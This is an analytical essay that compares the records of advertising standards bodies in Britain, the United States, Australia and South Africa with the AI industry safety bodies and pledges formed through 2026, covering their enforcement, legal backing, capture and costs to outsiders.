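# What the failures of advertising self-regulatory organisations suggest about AI industry safety bodies

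## What advertising standards bodies and AI safety bodies do

A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry sets up and pays for to write rules for its own companies and judge breaches of them. Stockbrokers, newspapers and film studios have had such bodies. Advertisers, agencies and media owners have founded them in dozens of countries, often borrowing from the code of advertising practice that the International Chamber of Commerce first issued in 1937. Because a self-regulatory organisation is private and its panels are not courts, whether companies do as it asks depends on a government that may legislate if the industry does nothing, publishers who turn away offending advertisements, a steady income for the organisation, and enough companies that see an advantage in remaining members.

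Some advertising bodies have lasted for more than half a century. Others closed, or lost much of their power, after a funding crisis, a court case or a dispute with their own members. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models of their time, now have a reason to study that record. Since 2023 they have been forming AI safety bodies, organisations that set or share safety practices for advanced models. The harms at issue are very different from those of misleading advertising, since a model might break into computer systems or help someone build a biological weapon. But in both industries, competing firms write rules for themselves and ask the public to trust the result.

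### One complaint, from code to sanction

An advertising standards body is a self-regulatory organisation that judges advertisements against a published code. Details vary by country, but the British procedure is fairly typical. Suppose a shampoo company promises, on posters and in a banner on its own website, that its product regrows hair within four weeks.

In Britain the Committee of Advertising Practice, which consists of advertisers, agencies and media owners, writes the advertising code, and a separate body, the Advertising Standards Authority, applies it. Advertisements must not mislead, harm or cause serious offence, and extra rules cover products such as alcohol, gambling and medicines. The rule that matters most for the shampoo is that an advertiser must hold documentary evidence for a factual claim before publishing it.

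Anyone who sees the poster can complain for free, and one complaint is enough. Competitors can complain too, but the Authority expects them to try to settle the matter with the advertiser first. Staff check whether the Authority has jurisdiction, meaning the right to judge a given company and order it to act. They drop complaints that show no plausible breach and settle many minor ones informally, without a ruling, when the advertiser agrees to change the wording.

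A poster claiming that a shampoo regrows hair is serious enough for an advertising standards body to investigate formally. Staff write to the company, asking for its evidence by a deadline. The burden of proof is on the company, not the complainant. If the company sends a clinical trial, staff, sometimes with an outside expert, check whether it tested this product on enough people and measured the effect the poster claims. Ignoring the letter is itself a breach of the code.

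Staff then draft a recommendation, and the Authority's Council decides. About two thirds of the Council's members have no connection with the advertising industry. If the Council upholds the complaint, the advertisement must not appear again in the same form. Either side has 21 days to ask an Independent Reviewer to look at the ruling, and must point to a substantial flaw in it or produce new evidence. The Reviewer can send a case back to the Council but cannot overturn the decision. In the United States and South Africa, a second panel hears appeals instead.

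The Authority's first penalty is to publish its rulings online, which it does every week with the company's name attached. Newspapers pick up the embarrassing ones. The Authority has no power to fine. If the shampoo company leaves its posters up, the Committee alerts poster owners and publishers, who decline the advertisement. This sanction, called media refusal, doesn't work on the banner because the company controls its own website, so the Authority instead names the company in a public list of advertisers that have not complied. The last step is referral to a legal backstop, a public authority that can take legal action against a company that ignores an industry ruling. For the shampoo company, that would be trading standards officers.

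The shampoo company may not be a member, meaning a company that has agreed to the body's rules. The British body's staff handle complaints about members and non-members in the same way. A levy, a small percentage added to advertising spending, pays for the work, and non-members pay it too.

### The advertising bodies

The British Advertising Standards Authority has judged advertisements since 1962. In the United States, the National Advertising Division, founded in 1971, mostly hears companies' challenges to their rivals' claims, with appeals to the National Advertising Review Board. Australia's Advertising Standards Council heard complaints from 1974 until it closed in 1996. Its successor, now called Ad Standards, began in 1998. The Advertising Standards Authority of South Africa went into liquidation in 2018, and the Advertising Regulatory Board took over its work the same year.

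The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media in 2019 and shut it down in 2024. The Alliance's members, who included large advertisers, agencies and online platforms, agreed on common definitions of the content beside which a brand might not want its advertisements to appear, a concern known in the trade as brand safety. The Alliance had no panel and did not take or judge complaints. It is included here because the AI bodies that exist so far look more like it than like the British Authority.

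### The AI bodies in December 2026

**The Frontier Model Forum** is the oldest of the AI safety bodies discussed here. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is an American non-profit in the tax category for trade associations. Its stated tasks are to identify good safety practice, support research, and share information between companies and with governments. Its website lists five workstreams, on biology, cyber, nuclear matters, the security of AI systems, and "frontier frameworks". The last covers safety frameworks, in which a company states which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. The Forum also runs an AI Safety Fund for outside research and a scheme for members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

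The Forum publishes briefs and technical reports, which come closest to the advertising industry's code. It has no equivalent of the later steps. Members of the public cannot complain to it that a company has broken its own safety framework, and it has no panel to rule on such complaints. The frameworks are voluntary public commitments. Many of them go back to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised the host governments that they would each publish one.

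**The Standards Authority for Frontier AI**, a tentative name, would go further if it comes into being. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight after a draft executive order stalled. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

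The fullest list of planned functions is in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The authority would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, work out how companies are to carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. Much of this has no counterpart at the Frontier Model Forum. Accreditation in particular would give the new body some leverage, because it could withhold accreditation from auditors.

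A good deal remains open, and the open points are the ones that decided the fate of advertising bodies:

- *Testing.* The working group has not settled whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this. Some in the group doubt that it has the resources for the job, and nobody has fixed how the two would divide the work.
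- *Membership.* The rules for joining are undecided, and so is the definition of a "frontier model". The authority would itself write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, though a capable enough model could bring them in later.
- *Enforcement.* Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the planners had not set out what powers the body would have over a company that breaks its standards.
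- *Leadership.* Names under discussion for the senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list.

The planners had apparently not launched the authority by early December, only weeks before the earlier of their two target dates. The details above all date from September and come mostly from unnamed sources, so the plan may have changed since.

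**The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities** overtook the planned authority days after news of it appeared. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing.

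Its four points, which appear in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, are layers of control inside and around each company. First, a company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same things. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

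The external auditor's role is similar to the Council's in the shampoo case, but narrower. Each company writes its own controls, and the auditor assesses whether they operate as intended. The four points include no equivalent of a common code, so a company with undemanding controls that function well could pass. The auditor reports its findings to the company's own board, and the four points do not require anyone to publish them.

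The accord also carries no penalty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism, and "morally binding" was Trump's own phrase. The signatories did write that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the enterprise. In mid-October the White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

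The task force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the first dates with them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The date for the board committee is the least firm, because the companies only "aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

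Press accounts differ on how firm the pledges are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding, but also writes that nobody knows what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed them. On that evidence, "voluntary" is the better word. The deadlines do let outsiders check in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the companies are to hire auditors by the end of December, probably before any industry authority exists to accredit them, so each will be choosing its own auditor by its own criteria.

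**The Dumfries House Principles** are the newest and loosest of the four. King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks that led to ten principles, published on 4 December. They cover human accountability, prudence at the frontier, environmental protection, and fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), humans are to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions.

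It is unclear whether any company has bound itself to the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The organisers' announcement, the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), describes people from those companies and Amazon as contributors and does not mention signatures. It also states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. The organisers' description deserves more weight because they ran the talks. Contributing to the principles is a weaker commitment than signing them, and no one has a mandate to judge whether companies keep to them.

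### Three kinds of failure

An industry body can fail in more than one way, and the differences matter for what one looks for.

*Closure* is the plainest failure. The body stops hearing cases or setting standards because it has lost its funding, its members or its legal permission to operate. The Australian council closed in 1996 and the Global Alliance for Responsible Media in 2024. A successor may follow, as in Australia, but complaints can go unheard in the meantime.

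*Loss of jurisdiction* means that the body survives but loses the right to judge some of the companies it used to judge. A court may rule that it has no authority over companies that never joined, as happened to the South African authority, or member companies may leave. Loss of jurisdiction can lead to closure, since the remaining members may wonder why they should pay for rules that their rivals can ignore.

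*Survival without effect* is the hardest failure to establish. The body keeps its staff, code and website, but companies behave as they would have without it. This cannot be proved, because nobody knows what they would otherwise have done. Indirect signs include companies ignoring rulings without consequence, rules that require only what members already did, and members rewriting a promise just when keeping it would put them at a disadvantage.

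The three kinds of failure do not apply equally to the four AI arrangements. Only the Frontier Model Forum and the planned authority are organisations that could close. None of the four yet has jurisdiction in the advertising sense, the right to judge a company and order it to act, so none can lose it. For now, the third kind of failure is the most relevant, and at least one insider has raised it. 李 reports that a person who had taken part in the Forum's work doubted that founding such bodies would solve the problem of governing AI, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public concern about risk.

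## How government pressure and legal backing give industry rules force

The charge that companies set up new institutions to answer public worry would have fitted the British Advertising Standards Authority in 1962. Commercial television had started in 1955 under a public authority with legal control over its advertisements, but no such authority supervised posters and newspapers. The government had also asked a committee under J. T. Molony to review consumer protection, and advertisers could guess that it would examine their industry. The Advertising Association, the trade's federation, set up the Committee of Advertising Practice in 1961 and the Authority a year later. Molony's committee advised against a statute for advertising, provided that the voluntary scheme worked and the Authority stayed independent.

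### How the British body got its legal backing

For its first twelve years the Authority was small, funded by the Advertising Association, and unknown to most of the public. In 1974 Shirley Williams, the minister for consumer protection in the new Labour government, told the industry to make the system work or expect legislation. The industry quickly introduced a levy, so that the Authority no longer depended on one trade association for money. It also enlarged the staff, gave people from outside advertising a stronger place on the Council, and ran advertisements telling the public how to complain.

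The Office of Fair Trading, a public agency, reviewed the system in 1978. It judged that the system worked fairly well but asked for a reserve power for the cases where it did not. The agency got that power ten years later, mainly because of a 1984 European directive. The directive required every member state to provide a legal remedy against misleading advertising, but let self-regulatory organisations handle complaints first. Under the British regulations of 1988, the head of the Office could ask the High Court to stop a misleading advertisement, and could also tell complainants to try the established channels first, which in practice meant the Authority.

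Tobyward soon tested the arrangement by continuing to advertise its slimming product, Speedslim, after the Authority had ruled against it. The Office went to court, and Mr Justice Hoffmann granted an injunction. He reasoned that advertisers would accept the rulings of their own bodies more readily if they knew that a court would ordinarily stop a company that ignored them. Trading standards officers took over the Office's role when the government wound it down in 2013 and 2014.

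This legal backstop enforces consumer law, not the advertising code. An officer has to show that an advertisement breaks the law, and merely offensive advertisements usually don't. To enforce its rules on offensiveness, the Authority still relies on publishers and on embarrassing advertisers.

Television and radio work differently because every broadcaster's licence obliges it to follow the Authority's rulings. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a broadcaster that refuses or revoke its licence. Ofcom has contracted out complaints about broadcast advertisements to the Authority since November 2004, and it approves changes to the broadcast code. Ofcom also chose the Authority as frontline regulator for the restrictions on advertising less healthy food that took effect in January 2026.

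Legal recognition has also exposed the Authority to court challenges. In 1989 an insurer, The Insurance Service, persuaded the High Court to quash a ruling because the Authority's procedure had been unfair. Although the Authority had no statutory power and no contract with the company, the judges held that they could review its decisions because a public official would otherwise have had to do the same work. Matthias Rath, a vitamin seller, argued in 2001 that the code restricted free speech without a basis in law. He lost, partly because the 1988 regulations had recognised the code's role. Sainsbury's lost a challenge in 2014 over a Tesco price comparison, and the network builder CityFibre lost one in 2019 over the use of the word "fibre" for broadband that runs partly on copper.

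In such cases judges ask whether the process was fair and the decision rational, not whether they would have decided the same way. Even this limited review helps the Authority, because a company that thinks a ruling unjust can challenge it in court, and one that loses there has a weaker excuse for ignoring the ruling.

### The American system of 1971

American advertisers acted under stronger pressure. In 1969 investigators working for the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, and then a panel of the American Bar Association, criticised the Federal Trade Commission as timid. The Commission's new leaders responded by ordering whole industries to hand over the evidence for their claims. They also began to demand corrective advertising, in which a company pays to retract its earlier claims. In 1971 three advertising trade associations joined the Council of Better Business Bureaus in founding the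 National Advertising Division and the National Advertising Review Board. Thirty of the Board's fifty original seats went to advertisers, ten to agencies and ten to the public.

The Division's only legal backing is the Commission's power over deceptive advertising. The Division can refer a company that won't cooperate to the Commission, but no statute gives the Division a role, and the Commission doesn't approve its rules.

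The Division kept operating after the political climate that produced it had changed. In 1978 the Commission proposed a ban on television advertising to young children, and in 1980 Congress responded by cutting back the Commission's powers. The Division probably survived because companies had found it useful for challenging rivals' claims, which costs far less there than suing under the Lanham Act, the federal statute on false advertising.

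### The bargain, and what happens when the threat fades

Economists who study self-regulation treat the bargain as a comparison of expected costs. Suppose a law would cost a company *L*. The chance of that law is *p* if the industry does nothing, and falls to *q* if the industry adopts its own rules and keeps them. Private rules that cost the company *c* are then worth accepting as long as

*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*

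Suppose a law would cost a company £10 million a year, and good behaviour would cut the probability of that law from 50% to 10%. The company then gains from any private rules that cost it less than £4 million a year. If ministers lose interest, and the probability of the law without good behaviour drops to 15% while good behaviour would still cut it to 10%, the company gains only from rules that cost less than £500,000 a year.

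The same inequality shows why a threat can also be too certain. If a law is coming whatever the industry does, *q* is as high as *p* and nobody has a reason to comply. The industry must therefore believe that the minister will legislate if it doesn't comply and hold off if it does. Even a believable threat may produce weak rules. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) modelled a regulator bargaining with a polluter and found that a weak threat could lead the two to settle for less pollution control than a law would have imposed.

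The threat of legislation also creates a free-rider problem, because a new law would affect the whole industry, while each company pays its own compliance costs. One shampoo maker that cheats hardly changes the chance of a law, so it would rather leave compliance to its rivals. The threat therefore tends to lead industries to set up self-regulatory bodies without making every company obey them.

Online advertising is a fairly clear example of an industry body weakening as the threat of regulation faded. The Network Advertising Initiative formed around 2000, when the Federal Trade Commission was pressing companies that tracked people across websites. Dixon (2007), in a report for the World Privacy Forum, found that the Initiative began with about a dozen members and had shrunk to two by 2003, after the Commission's attention had moved elsewhere. Membership recovered when the Commission returned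 to the subject later in the decade. Some early members had closed in the dot-com crash, so fading pressure can't explain the whole fall, but renewed pressure explains the recovery fairly well.

People in advertising tend to explain it differently. The New Zealand ASA's *1980's*, a short official history, quotes Ross George, then chairman of the industry's code committee, as saying in 1985 that self-regulation works because "the reputation of advertising lies in its own hands". Three years later the industry replaced the sub-committee that had judged complaints with a panel of three public and three industry members, whose public chair had the casting vote. The Minister of Consumer Affairs launched the panel. Reputation surely matters, but New Zealand's parliament had passed a Fair Trading Act against misleading conduct in 1986, and an industry would be unlikely to admit in its annual report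 that it had acted out of fear.

### The executive order that stalled

The strongest pressure in AI so far came in June 2026, without a threat of legislation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June on AI and cybersecurity did not compel companies to share information about new models, as Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted. Its text commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). Within weeks, though, the administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the moves excessive.

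The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the result a de facto licensing scheme in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. In the terms of the inequality, the companies were already bearing part of *L* and could not predict the next burden. They became keen on having a regulator. Satya Nadella, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's July proposal, which included federal oversight.

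The administration was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the plan aimed to satisfy Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by inconsistent treatment. A draft executive order then circulated within the administration. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described it as calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models. Progress had reportedly stopped by 28 August, when Hess (2026) covered the story in *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body*.

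Accounts differ on why it stopped. 李 attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, while Stan reports only that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Zuckerberg did speak to Trump in the week of 17 August, but The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that Trump placed the call and that Zuckerberg didn't ask him to drop the plan. Zuckerberg argued that anyone appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. These accounts are compatible, since opposition from two prominent chief executives would make an already divided administration slower to act, but nothing public shows that the call was decisive.

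By early September, the argument was about how much self-regulation to have. In *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, Constantin (2026) describes the two remaining options as a body modelled on FINRA, funded by the companies it would oversee, and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film studios'.

The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government involved itself further, according to unnamed sources in 李's summary. Shirley Williams had also told an industry to organise itself, but she said what would happen if it failed, and no one has reported the White House doing the same. Asking the companies to agree first also gives a veto to whichever one most prefers the present arrangements, because the government waits for as long as they disagree.

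The accord of 29 September fits the theory closely. Zuckerberg, who drafted it, was one of the regulator's critics, and Huang gathered support for it among the other guests. Stan reports that the idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. A company that fears a law has good reason to offer lawmakers something milder. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). That remark lowers *p* for a signatory deciding how much to spend on its new controls.

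Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and he may mean it. The dates the companies agreed with the task force in December are firmer than anything in the September text.

### What the Congress of January 2027 could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer (November 2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong legislation had become much more likely. A bill still needs Trump's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto, so a federal law obliging AI companies to join a supervised body looks less likely than not before the next president takes office in January 2029. The threat can work sooner than the law, however, because a chief executive who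 expects a subpoena has a reason to hire an auditor before it arrives.

Proposals include a draft bill that Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, published in June, and blueprints from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California, New York and Illinois have gone further and passed laws on frontier AI.

California's law, known as SB 53, is already in force and comes closest to a British-style backstop. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This gives some legal force to promises that began as voluntary, but each company chooses what to promise. ARI points out that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. British trading standards officers, by contrast,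 apply a test of misleading advertising that advertisers did not write.

State laws also complicate the federal bargain. Companies want Congress to override them (preemption) and might accept federal rules in return. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) warns that if preemption came first, companies would for some time face neither state laws nor a working federal system. Congress can override state law in a sentence, but the evaluation methods and trained assessors that the federal system needs would take years to build. ARI wants preemption only after a strong federal system exists, and only on the subject that system covers.

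### How FINRA differs from a voluntary body

FINRA, the model for both the stalled order and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is a private organisation funded by fees from brokerage firms. It is self-regulatory in the sense that brokers help shape its rules, but those rules get their force from statute.

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains how FINRA works. Every firm that trades securities for customers must join FINRA, as must the staff who deal for it, and no other body competes for their registration. FINRA writes rules on matters such as treatment of customers, record-keeping and fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve them. Large changes go through public comment first and often take a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC can reverse them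 within 60 days. FINRA inspects and investigates firms, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

| Body | Who must follow its rules | Who outside the industry approves them | Its strongest penalty | Public authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Every US brokerage firm, by law | SEC | Permanent bar from the business | SEC |
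| Advertising Standards Authority, press, posters and online | All advertisers, by industry practice | Nobody | Media refusal | Trading standards officers, for misleading claims |
| Advertising Standards Authority, television and radio | Broadcasters, through their licences | Ofcom | Order to drop the advertisement | Ofcom |
| National Advertising Division | Companies that agree to take part | Nobody | Publicity and referral | Federal Trade Commission |
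| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported in September | Undecided | Nobody | Not set out | None |

Membership in the brokers' self-regulatory body became compulsory in stages. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers' associations to register with the SEC, and FINRA's predecessor did so the following year. Firms could stay out, but this was expensive because members could refuse them the discounts that dealers gave one another. Congress did not require the remaining firms to join until 1983.

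American constitutional law requires a public agency to keep the final word over any powers Congress gives a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with the power to pull a model from the market would face the same legal question, probably in its first serious case. An executive order would be a weak legal basis for such a power, because the SEC is the only federal agency that Congress has expressly allowed to delegate powers to industry bodies of this kind (Fortune, 2026), and it regulates securities.

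### Proposals to put an AI body on the same footing

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body in which participation would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. Companies would submit their most capable models for up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, according to the passage that SiliconANGLE quotes. The leading companies would fund the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community.

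Hassabis's plan would get its force from the second step, which somebody in government would have to take. Advertising suggests that this can happen, but Britain's advertising self-regulator got legal backing twenty-six years after it was founded.

Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposed in April, before any of the official plans became public, that Congress pass a statute creating a new supervising agency and requiring every company above certain thresholds to join a single body. The thresholds might combine computing power, revenue and research spending. The body would be the Frontier Model Forum, which already has most of the major developers as members but lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit further safety results before release. If the developer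 released it without them, the Forum could suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could sue.

The main argument for compulsion is that it would free companies from a race in which a developer that spends longer on testing releases later and loses customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic gave roughly this reason when it dropped a safety promise earlier in 2026. A rule that binds every competitor removes the penalty for caution. Honest advertisers had a similar interest in a body that could stop a rival's false claims, which is one reason industries sometimes ask for legal backing instead of merely submitting to it.

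Others doubt that an industry body should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block releases from its first day. OpenAI's June blueprint would make a government evaluation compulsory, but the evaluator could not block a model, and a company could release it if the evaluator missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had the staff to keep up. Staffing would limit an industry body with a thirty-day window in the same way.

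### The objection from capture

A regulator is at clear risk of capture, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it regulates, when those companies fund it and sit on its board. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded evaluator with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues note a worry that public members develop their own interests over time and the board drifts.

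Khan adds that in fast-moving technology, a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence, especially from the party that understands the technology best, which in AI is the regulated company. ARI would let developers advise on standards but not set them. It points out that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

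Thomas accepts the risk but replies that every alternative has it too. Technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and a supervised body would replace some of this with published proposals, public comment and an agency that could overrule the result. This is a fair argument for preferring a supervised body to the status quo, but it offers little support for the plan that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now pursuing, which keeps the industry's role but has no supervisor.

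In the brokerage industry, government supervision did not prevent dealers from capturing their own regulator, but it did allow a repair. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq market were avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The dealers' regulator, FINRA's predecessor, had not stopped them, although the SEC had supervised it for more than fifty years. The SEC then forced changes, including more seats for the public on the board, whereas a voluntary body would have had to reform itself.

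An AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, perhaps a dozen compared with more than 3,000 firms. Thomas thinks a small membership is easier to watch, but asks for strong independent directors and whistleblower protection because each member would be so powerful. The final sanction is a harder problem. If FINRA bars a brokerage firm, its customers will find another within days. Barring one of about five frontier companies would cut off a supplier to hospitals, banks and the government, and both the company and the regulator would know this. Suspending a single model is a more believable threat, and the June export controls showed that a company will comply with a suspension.

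Nguyen and colleagues propose separating the writing of safety specifications from the running of tests. The specifications would be paid for entirely with money from outside the industry, and AI companies would fund only the shared testing equipment. This would weaken the financial route to capture, but it would do less to prevent capture through expertise, because most of the people able to test frontier models work for the companies that make them.

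### The objection from outsiders' costs

An industry body can also harm companies that had no part in writing its rules. Established firms can afford lawyers, auditors and weeks of testing, but a newcomer may not. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. 李 reports similar fears that the Standards Authority for Frontier AI could become an entry barrier, and that open-source developers in particular would struggle to take part in setting its standards.

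Thomas thinks the danger is smaller in AI than among brokers, many of which are small family firms. Training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance adds little to the cost of entry. Public comment would also let potential entrants and their investors object to a rule before it took effect.

That answer works for a company that trains a frontier model from scratch, but less well for a developer that cheaply improves an open model and ends up above a capability threshold, or for a university group that releases its model free and has no revenue to pay an auditor. Thomas's thresholds of revenue and research spending would exempt most of these. A threshold based on capability alone would not, and the planned authority's benchmarks might amount to such a threshold. It would also track the danger best, because a free model that can help someone attack a power grid is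 equally dangerous whether its developer is rich or poor.

Who pays for the test therefore matters more than who has to take it. If the body charged every developer the same fee, it would burden the smallest most. If the large companies paid for the body to test small developers' models, most of the objection would no longer apply, but the large companies would be paying to certify their competitors.

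## What happens to a company that ignores a ruling

Courts and regulators deal with only a handful of the companies that refuse to follow an advertising ruling. For the rest, a standards body depends on newspapers, poster companies, search engines and other businesses to penalise them.

### When obeying is the cheaper choice

A company obeys when obeying costs less than the loss it expects from the sanction. With media refusal, that loss is roughly the value of the campaign multiplied by the share of the audience that the advertisement can no longer reach. Call the cost of withdrawing the advertisement *W*, the value of the campaign *V*, and the share of the audience that member publishers and broadcasters control *s*. The company obeys when

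*W* < *s* × *V*

In an invented example, withdrawing an advertisement and replacing it with a corrected one costs a company £2 million, and the campaign is worth £10 million. If members control 90% of the audience, ignoring the ruling costs the company £9 million, so it obeys. If they control 15%, ignoring the ruling costs £1.5 million, so the company leaves the advertisement running. The two costs are equal when members control 20% of the audience.

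Sanctions also add up. If the company facing a 15% refusal expects bad press to cost it another £1 million in sales, its total expected loss rises to £2.5 million and it complies. The effect of a refusal depends on the share of the audience whose publishers actually refuse the ad. If publishers covering 90% of the audience agree to refuse it but half of them forget to check, the refusal covers only 45%.

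Some sellers will not obey a ruling at any realistic level of *s*. A worthless slimming pill sells only because of the false claim, so its seller would rather keep the claim and lose nine tenths of its audience than withdraw it and lose the whole £10 million. Media refusal still keeps the claim from those nine tenths, and unlike bad publicity, it works whether or not the advertiser minds.

### Who has to act for each sanction

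*Media refusal* requires publishers and broadcasters to give up revenue. In Britain their trade associations belong to the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP). Under CAP's January 2025 compliance procedures, these associations ensure that their members enforce the advertising code, usually by writing it into their terms for accepting advertisements. A newspaper that refuses an advertisement is therefore applying its own contract.

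Australian television has a tighter arrangement, described in Deloitte Access Economics' *Assessing the benefits of a self-regulatory advertising complaints handling system* (2017). Free TV Australia, the commercial stations' trade body, reviews commercials before they air. When the standards body rules against a commercial and the advertiser doesn't act, Free TV withdraws its approval and notifies the stations, so one office's decision covers all commercial free-to-air television.

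A publisher can refuse only the advertisements it knows about, so the Committee sends out alerts. According to CAP's *How the system works*, an alert names the company, describes the breach and, if possible, includes a picture of the advertisement. In some alerts the Committee asks media owners to refuse the company's advertisements, and in milder ones it asks them to consult its advice staff first. An alert can cover a whole trade if the problem is widespread. The Committee can also ask members outside the media to act. Royal Mail, for example, can withdraw its bulk postage discount, which may make a direct-mail campaign too expensive to run. South Africa's authority sent alerts even about companies that had never joined, and one of those companies took the authority to court.

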